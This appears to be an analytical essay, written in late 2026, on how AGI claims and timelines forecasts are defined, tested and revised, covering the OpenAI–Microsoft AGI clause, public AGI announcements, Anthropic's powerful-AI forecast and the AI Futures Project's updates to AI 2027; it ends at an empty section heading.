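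In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI was trying to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, and Fortune (2025) describes the nearly year-long negotiations with Microsoft as the main obstacle. Under the new agreement, OpenAI's board could no longer end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own. The announcement did not clarify the definition of AGI or give criteria for the panel to apply.

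The same deal made the definition less important, because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now had a fixed end date. The next deal, in April 2026, did the same for the revenue payments.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
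| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for outside developers | Until AGI | Ended |

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

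OpenAI said the new terms would make the partnership more predictable. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, also gives a more immediate reason. OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned that this could break their contract. The companies therefore dropped the AGI clause during a renegotiation that began over something else, and its removal does not show that either company thought AGI was near.

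A fixed end date appeals to both sides because it makes the total payment easier to predict. Suppose OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion a year from the start of 2026. If payments ended when the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would receive $20 billion if that happened at the end of 2027 and $90 billion if it happened at the end of 2034. The total would depend on progress in AI, whether OpenAI chose to declare AGI, and how the panel interpreted a vague phrase. If payments instead ran through 2030, Microsoft would receive $50 billion however AGI was defined, or less if the payments reached the cap.

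By accepting the date, OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying earlier, but it received a cap on payments and the freedom to use other clouds in return. The concession is therefore at most weak evidence that OpenAI did not expect a panel to verify AGI soon.

### Brockman and Huang announce AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after the clause ended. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

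Earlier in the year he had described himself as "70 to 80% there". R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that in the same interview he expected AGI within a couple of years and described it as AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Using a computer was one of Astra's main new abilities, so he may simply have seen evidence that satisfied his earlier idea. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces and not in the single moment he once predicted. But he had never given a threshold, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining 20 to 30% came from a better model and how much from a lower standard.

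Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was less guarded. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that he had already made the claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved, and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. He also put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero. He gave no definition of AGI in September. If AGI existed in March, a model released in September cannot have brought it, so either he had changed the definition or one of the claims was wrong.

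The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to this. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes him accusing Huang of trying to take over "a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and judged that Astra met one or two of the points. According to Fortune, he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did have one, because Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out.

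Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes a similar complaint about Marcus's list. It argues that he had helped develop an earlier definition of AGI and then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. That is a fair reason to doubt his verdict on Astra, but even if all ten requirements are too strict, Huang's claim still can't be checked without a definition.

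### Interest or distance?

One explanation for these disputes is that companies define AGI to suit their financial interests. In a 2025 article on the Microsoft deal, The Decoder noted that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" only months before his company tied billions of dollars to it. The contract's history fits this explanation fairly well. OpenAI would gain if the contract's definition of AGI were met early, and Microsoft would gain if it were met late, so neither could safely let the other define the term. Once the term had no legal consequences, OpenAI's president could use it freely at a product launch.

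Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has a more innocent explanation, which doesn't require anyone to have moved the definition. A vague target can seem clear from a distance, and people naturally begin to dispute it as they get closer. Suppose AI meets a loose definition of AGI in 2026 and a strict one in 2034. A forecaster in 1986 could reasonably ignore the difference between 40 and 48 years. By 2024 the two dates were two and ten years away, so her answer depended mainly on which definition she meant.

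The interviews in Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), support Irving. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the early language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even if they did them badly. He treats generality and ability as separate dimensions. Joscha Bach, who helped establish the term AGI, thinks current systems still fall short because they need enormous amounts of data and computing to learn what they know. The two had little reason to notice that they meant different things by AGI when no machine was either general or good at reasoning.

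Irving's argument explains why there is a dispute, while commercial interest helps explain who announces AGI and when. If Irving is right, the present dispute is no reason to discard the long-range forecasts of the 2010s, because forecasters could have agreed on the direction and rough distance of something they had not defined precisely. Commercial interest makes an announcement weak evidence that AGI has arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that Astra meets her own definition of AGI. She thinks there is an 80% chance that Huang would announce AGI if Astra meets it and a 60% chance if it doesn't, because he has chips to sell either way. His post should then raise her estimate only to about 36%. A demonstration of the abilities in her definition could raise it much further.

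### What Anthropic predicted

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "powerful AI" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do through a computer, and would carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In March 2025 Anthropic sent recommendations to the White House science office and wrote in a blog post about them that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

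In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to make this prediction testable. Anthropic had stated it with varying confidence. The company wrote "we expect" in the blog post, but in the submission it claimed only that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027, and Amodei allowed in his essay that they might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed a probability of about 50%.

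He then asked what a system of this kind would be able to do, and arrived at three abilities:

- It could run AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- In most relevant scientific fields, it could do virtually all the remote research work of any single company or laboratory, once it had enough context.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

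The forecast would be clearly false if AI systems obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first four months, but allowed the first six. He thought the condition about AI research would be the easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies. The other two could take longer, because a capable system might need time to learn each job, or its developer might keep it for internal use.

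This conversion is a reasonable reading of Anthropic's description, though it leaves some things out, such as the "extremely good novels" that Amodei's system could write. Greenblatt also considered a weaker reading, in which a machine is smarter than any one Nobel Prize winner but lacks the variety of thinking found in a large company. Such a machine might be able to do any single job without being able to replace the whole research staff. He rejected this reading because it fits badly with a "country" of geniuses. If Anthropic did mean the weaker version, his probability for the strong version would not apply to it without a bridge probability.

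### Why Greenblatt gave it 6%

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, although he thought it more likely than not within ten years. His main reason was METR's trend in time horizons. In November 2025, that trend pointed to a 50% horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and an 80% horizon of about three hours. Automating an AI company's engineers would require much more, because AI would have to match the best of them on their hardest and messiest work, and he expected the last few missing skills to take a long time. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster, since engineering is only one of several inputs.

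He considered several reasons why progress might be faster than the trend implied. A major breakthrough could speed it up, but he thought breakthroughs large enough to break a trend come roughly once a decade. He was more sympathetic to people who distrusted the trend altogether. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software engineering on its own, and it had since become fairly good at it, so another 18 months might be enough to automate the job. This made him less certain, but he still thought powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027, even if AI had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026.

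The two probabilities, 50% for Anthropic and 6% for Greenblatt, determine how much the outcome should count for each side. If powerful AI does not arrive, the result favours Greenblatt by a factor of about 1.9, because his view gave it a 94% chance and Anthropic's gave it 50%. If it does arrive, the result favours Anthropic by a factor of about 8.3. Someone who began undecided between the two views should be 65% confident in Greenblatt's after a miss, or 89% confident in Anthropic's after a hit. If Anthropic meant 25% rather than 50%, a miss would favour Greenblatt by a factor of only 1.25, so a miss is hard to learn from when a company leaves its probability unstated.

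### The interim milestones

Waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to prepare if Anthropic was right, so Greenblatt worked out what should happen beforehand if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. He took the sequence of events from the AI 2027 scenario and judged that the world in October 2025 was about four months behind it. That left 17 months for developments that take about 27 months in the scenario, so he compressed them into roughly 60% of the time.

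| Date | Engineering tasks AI usually completes inside the company | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 1.5 hours of human work | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | A day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Many months | 5 times |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | – |
| February 2027 | Virtually all AI research and development | – |

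Anthropic never endorsed these milestones. They assume fairly smooth progress, so someone who expected a sudden breakthrough could see all of them missed and still keep the forecast for March 2027.

Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% horizons to estimate how long a task AI could complete inside a company. On that basis, the March milestone was nearly on time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, which halves to six, slightly less than a working day. The later milestones were running much later. METR's update of 20 November 2026 gave recent models such as GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, which halves to 20. The June milestone required 80 hours. At METR's latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach that length two doublings after Astra's release, around April 2027, ten months late. If "many months" means at least three,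 AI would reach the September milestone in early 2028, about 17 months late.

These delays are rough estimates, because halving was only Greenblatt's guess at the relation in late 2025 and METR has since changed its tasks. OpenAI's 46% success rate on its staff's two-to-four-hour tasks suggests AI was even further behind, but those tasks were not the random sample Greenblatt had in mind.

The evidence on speed is more favourable to Anthropic, if its own staff are right. The AI Futures Project cites an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which staff reported a geometric mean speed-up of four times, ahead of the June milestone. It also cites a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7 times for all AI research labour, and a METR study that found only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The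 estimates also cover different work, and employees can easily overrate how much AI helps them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project settled on a speed-up of two times for coding. On that estimate, Anthropic had not yet reached the June milestone in the spring.

Greenblatt had also published a forecast that, by December 2026, AI would complete tasks of nearly a day and speed up engineers by 1.75 times, roughly what the compressed timeline required in March. METR's horizons rose faster than he expected. Revenue did too. He expected AI companies to reach about $100 billion a year by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure in July 2026. He had already revised his views in April, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under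 30%. He now also expected that, by the end of 2026, AI would manage software tasks that would take humans years, if the results were cheap and easy to check.

Progress was faster than Greenblatt expected, at least on METR's measure, but slower than Anthropic's forecast seemed to require. In November 2025, he had planned to move his own dates earlier in this case, and he thought Anthropic should move its dates later. Both changes are consistent because the results fell between the two forecasts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, already sounded more modest. It projected that AI could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks in 2027, if the trend held, whereas the timeline required two-week tasks by June 2026.

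The original forecast can't be called false until July 2027, but all of this makes it much less likely to come true unless progress speeds up sharply. Greenblatt had calculated that even if AI met the June milestones on time, he would raise his estimate only from 6% to about 15%.

### Ninety per cent of which code?

Amodei made a shorter-range forecast in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline fell in September 2025. Whether the forecast came true depends on whose code is counted, which he did not specify.

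On the broadest reading, which covers all code everywhere, he was clearly wrong. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the forecast, and Claude graded it F. It estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is poor evidence for the exact percentages, but both estimates are so far below the forecast's 90% that the exact figures hardly matter.

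In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt concluded in October 2025 that the forecast had not come true even if Amodei meant only Anthropic, though AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to its shared codebase. Amodei disagreed, calling the prediction "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

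Part of the disagreement may come from throwaway scripts, which engineers run once and delete. Suppose that in one week AI writes 7,000 of the 10,000 lines a team adds to its product, and 39,000 of the 40,000 lines in its throwaway scripts. AI then wrote 70% of the product code but 92% of all the code. Amodei could be right about all the code and Greenblatt about the product code.

The share is even higher if only one programmer's code is counted. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. AI's share of his code was therefore 100%, but he led the team that made the tool, so he is hardly a typical programmer. By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the whole company's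 merged code at over 80% in May 2026. If the company could claim no more than that eight months after the deadline, the share of merged code was probably below 90% in September 2025.

Amodei made the forecast while talking about jobs, which suggests he meant commercially useful code in general. The forecast fails on that reading, and it probably fails for Anthropic's merged code too. It succeeds only for some teams and individuals, or if throwaway code counts. Anyone who picks one of those denominators after September 2025 does so knowing the result.

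The share of code that Claude writes is also a poor guide to progress towards powerful AI. In 2025, when Claude already wrote much of their code, Anthropic employees estimated that it made them only 20 to 40% more productive. Engineers who no longer write the code themselves still have to decide what to build and check that it works. A forecaster should therefore move her date for automated AI research much less on learning that the share has risen from 80% to 90% than on learning that engineers have become twice as fast.

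### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has set milestones closer to Greenblatt's conditions than to the old AGI clause. In October 2025 it announced that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described these as internal goals and warned that the dates might be quite wrong, so it is unclear how far they are forecasts.

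On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. This goal is much more specific than AGI, and the claim is modest enough to be plausible.

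Outsiders still can't easily check whether OpenAI has met the goal, because OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements. It once had to share that role with an independent panel, but now holds it alone again. The definition also doesn't set a success rate. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed had needed human intervention. An intern who works "under human direction" may need help, but a system that needed help on 10% of its tasks and one that needed it on 90% could both meet the definition, even though the first would be much more useful to a laboratory.

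The 2028 goal is more loosely defined so far, which makes its date less informative. The Decoder reported that when Altman and Pachocki discussed the goal in 2025, they said they would "define what that means" when the time came. If OpenAI publishes the required tasks, the success rate and the permitted amount of human help before it has a candidate system, outsiders will be able to forecast whether it will meet the March 2028 milestone and later check whether it did. If it sets these criteria afterwards, anyone forecasting the milestone today must also predict what OpenAI will count as success.

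## How the AI 2027 forecasts were revised

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones in advance, which OpenAI has not yet done for 2028. The project also publishes its probabilities and forecasting model, and revises them every few months. Outsiders can therefore usually work out why a forecast date moved, although the group has sometimes changed its evidence, measures and model in the same update.

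The group's best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario dated 3 April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates coding by early 2027 and builds superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) before the year ends. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which it slows.

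Two versions of a forecasting model accompanied the story. One extended METR's trend in time horizons until the horizons were long enough for AI to do a programmer's job. The other estimated when AI would master the RE-Bench research problems, then added time for the gaps between those tidy problems and real work.

### Three dates for one milestone

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines three kinds of date that its authors have reported. The modal year is the year a milestone is most likely to arrive. The median date is when the chance that it has arrived reaches 50%. The third is the date the model outputs when every input is set to its median value.

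The median is later than the mode because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but not decades before it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is the middle of 2029, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

The third date can differ from the model's median. Suppose a milestone requires two steps in sequence, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. If both steps take their median time of two years, the total is four years. But only four of the nine possible combinations take four years or less, and the other five take at least seven, so the median total is seven years. To account for this, the group runs its model many times with randomly drawn inputs and takes the median of the results.

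Each forecaster then adjusts the model's results for factors it leaves out. In January 2026, Lifland's date for full coding automation was about 1.5 years later than the model's, but his date for AGI was 1.5 years earlier because the model did not include the automation of hardware research or of the wider economy.

When AI 2027 appeared, its authors' modal (single most likely) year was 2027, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving that quickly. Some newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians or with results calculated from median inputs. By that measure, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved about three and a half years by January 2026, while his median had moved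 about two and a half.

### The medians since 2018

The group has reconstructed both men's median dates for AGI. It now uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 |
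| Early 2020 | About 2050 | 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 50% chance of a "point of no return" by then |
| August 2021 to early 2022 | 2029 | Progress went mostly as he expected |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | No reason given for the drop, which came in the year he joined OpenAI |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 | The argument about gaps between benchmarks and real work; slower gains from pretraining |
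| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose reasoning he broadly accepted |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Forecast made after the new model of December 2025 |

| Date of forecast | Lifland's median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Thought people who work on AI were biased towards early dates |
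| July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU tests |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Does not remember exactly; probably GPT-4 and another forecaster's earlier dates |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly, time spent around people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the timelines model; high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from both versions of the model |
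| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; "downlift" |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Model results plus his own adjustments |

The first two entries for Kokotajlo are guesses, because he had given only a probability for 2040. If the chance of AGI arriving each year, given that it had not yet arrived, were constant, his answers would imply medians of about 2061 and 2047.

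The early entries also concern different events. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave 30% on a Metaculus question about human-machine parity. The AI Futures Project notes that this question could resolve before TED-AI arrives, but that he read it as meaning something like TED-AI. His 30% therefore belongs in a history of his views on TED-AI. As an answer to the question Metaculus asked, it was probably lower than his own views implied, because he was forecasting a harder milestone.

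The largest drop in Kokotajlo's column, from 2050 to 2030 within a single year, coincides with a switch from forecasting HLMI to forecasting a "point of no return". The new event could come earlier, because people could lose the ability to change the outcome before machines can do every task. OpenAI released GPT-3 that summer, so he may well have learned a lot, but the record does not show how much of the 20-year drop came from evidence and how much from the change in what he was forecasting.

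Lifland's column is easier to interpret because he gives more reasons for his changes, though they vary in quality. The 2022 test scores were clearly evidence. Spending time around people who forecast earlier dates is a good reason to change his forecast only if they know something he doesn't. He says he doesn't remember exactly why he changed his forecast in mid-2024.

### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

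In 2025 the group's main milestone on the way to AGI was the superhuman coder, an AI that could do the programming in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. The group later replaced this milestone with the Automated Coder (AC), which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group considers AC somewhat easier to reach.

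AC still requires AI to do the whole job. An AI that makes engineers 20 times as fast may be useless without them if it cannot do one essential task. A company that had to choose between the AI and its engineers would then keep the engineers. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer from interviews, surveys or experiments that AC had arrived.

The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. TED-AI extends the requirement to virtually all cognitive work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) loosens the wording slightly by also describing TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. An AI could do every office job adequately without matching the top expert in each field, so forecasters should keep to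 the stricter definition.

The main revisions since April 2025 fall into these categories:

| Date | What moved | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland's AGI median, 2031 to 2033 | Corrected model and new evidence |
| August to November 2025 | Kokotajlo's AGI median, 2028 to 2030 | New evidence, and a new reading of old evidence |
| December 2025 | The model's date for full coding automation, three to five years later | Corrected model and changed threshold |
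| April 2026 | AC, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | New evidence, changed measure and, for Kokotajlo, a lower required time horizon |
| August 2026 | AC, slightly earlier | Changed measure, corrected model and an explicit new condition |
| November 2026 | SAR, to 2027 from about 2030 (Lifland) and the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) | New evidence |

### titotal's critique and the new model

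In mid-2025, a critic who writes under the name titotal took apart the models behind the scenario. The main target was superexponential growth, the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. All future doublings together then take

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

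The horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, whether it starts at a minute or a day, so a forecast built this way depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on what AI can do today. titotal objected that no data supported the shape and that the choice of curve was arbitrary.

Kokotajlo and Lifland conceded that the choice was fairly arbitrary. They still thought some acceleration was plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Lifland had given superexponential growth a 45% chance. He said that someone who ruled it out but accepted the rest of the model should still give more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

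titotal also criticised the authors for setting a date for mastery of RE-Bench by judgement when they had a curve fitted to the scores. Lifland defended judgement as a supplement to data. But the authors accepted that this date fitted badly with their time-horizon forecasts, and that a graph they had promoted did not closely represent the model's typical path. They also dropped one argument for superexponential growth and paid titotal $500. They had by then updated the model, whose two versions gave medians of 2029 and 2030 and a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

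At first they doubted that the critique would move their overall forecasts much. Lifland later added that it might, and in July he moved his median date for AGI later by two years. He cited corrections to the model and "downlift", apparently a reference to a METR experiment in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Only the experiment was new evidence about AI, but forecasters should also revise a forecast when they find a mistake in the calculation behind it.

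The more someone relied on the model, the more a correction to it should change their forecast. One reader complained that the authors had tuned the inputs to match their intuitions, so the model could add little to them. Lifland agreed that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the model, but pointed out that the modelling had changed both his views and Kokotajlo's.

The AI Futures Project replaced the old model in December. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland's own date moved by less, because he had never fully trusted the old model. In April 2025, when the old model gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, he said 2030. By January 2026, his median for full coding automation was early 2032. His date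 had moved back by less than two years, but it would have moved further if the definition had stayed the same, because the new milestone was easier to reach.

### One year instead of three

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

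Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to four months and Lifland to 4.5. One reason was new evidence that recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. The other reasons were the faster trend on METR's new task suite and a further look at the existing data.

Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought AC required. He had assumed that an AI would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but he reduced this to one-year tasks because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This could be seen as lowering the bar, since the same model now needs less progress to reach the milestone.

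The definition of AC had not changed. It still depended on whether a company would rather give up its engineers or its AI, and the horizon was only Kokotajlo's estimate of how capable AI must be before the company would rather give up its engineers. If a model is more useful than its horizon suggested, that is evidence that AC requires a shorter horizon. If he had been forecasting "an AI with a three-year horizon", shortening the horizon would have defined a different event, and he would have had to keep the old forecast open.

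The cut to the requirement therefore reflected learning about the milestone, but the evidence was thin. He based it on his impression of one model, and nobody had measured how a company's preference varies with models' time horizons. The cut also risks double counting. Opus 4.6 supported the faster trend because of its measured horizon, so it could also support the lower requirement only if it was more useful than expected for a model with that horizon. Lowering the requirement after an impressive model is fair if the forecaster would have raised it after a disappointing one.

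A calculation that assumes steady doublings gives a rough estimate of how much it mattered to cut the required horizon from three years to one. The best public systems of early 2026 had an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. If a year is 2,000 working hours, a three-year horizon was about 12 doublings away and a one-year horizon about 10.4. Twelve doublings at the earlier rate of 5.5 months each take 66 months, and 10.4 at the revised rate of four months each take about 42. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of the 24 months saved, depending on which change is made first, and the faster trend for the rest. In the full model progress can accelerate, so its dates moved by less. Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update mentions no such cut in his requirement.

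### Uplift, revenue and a new condition

By August the group was unhappy with time horizons as its only guide to AC. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponded to AC, or whether any finite one did. They added two other ways to estimate when AC would arrive, one based on revenue and one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers.

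An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u today, the amount above 1 doubles every d months, and AC corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. These give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts AC in spring 2028. If AC required an uplift of 32, as it does in the full model, the date would be less than four months later. The estimate of today's uplift matters far more. METR's highest measured figure, 1.2, gives a wait of 33 months, while the fourfold speed-up in Anthropic's staff survey gives 13 months.

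The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of its coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the rise could come from the change of sample and statistic. The AI Futures Project lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

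The group fitted a curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. It then guessed how much a company would earn when it had just reached AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing a company reserves for customers, so the group gave uplift the most weight.

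All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered the probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

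The August update also made the forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, the group's supplementary material had implied that its dates allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, while some authors had assumed there would be none.

The condition that nobody slows down changes the event being forecast, and it can change the probability a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if governments or companies do. If she thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, her unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. Someone who compares an August date with an earlier one, or with a Metaculus median, needs to allow for this difference. The condition does help people who want a slowdown, because they can argue for one without lowering the forecast that worries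 them.

### How fast reality followed the scenario

Another way to forecast is to write a detailed scenario, compare it with events, estimate how fast events are progressing relative to it, and adjust the remaining dates to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) did this in February and found that quantitative measures were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

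The single figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averages over categories gave 58 to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category averages. Results varied widely between categories. Revenue was about 80% of the predicted level, but AI's speed-up of research was far behind, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was when the scenario began.

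The AI Futures Project raised the overall figure to about 75% in July and to between 70 and 90% in August. By then it had removed some predictions whose dates had passed and begun to estimate the speed-up separately for public and internal models, so the rise from 65% reflects changes in the measure as well as new data.

The scenario reaches full coding automation at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 2.33 years (1.75 / 0.75) and happen in mid-2027. At 60%, it would happen in early 2028. Kokotajlo gave the comparison only a little weight and moved his AC date one month earlier because of it. One reason for caution in the February grading is that its authors expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow.

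AI 2027's worst miss was on how prominent AI would be among the public's concerns. The survey its authors had chosen showed no progress, but they felt that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. One reader preferred the survey, because forecasters mostly meet people who are interested in AI. One author agreed that readers without other evidence of their own should trust the survey over the authors' impressions. Another objection was that public attention does not make AI more capable, so it should not have been included in an estimate of technical pace. That is a good reason to score it separately, but the original prediction should still count as a miss.

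In the scenario, China also consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, and OpenBrain is secure against well-resourced criminals. The group saw no sign that China had consolidated its projects, and doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had achieved that level of security.

### The revision of November 2026

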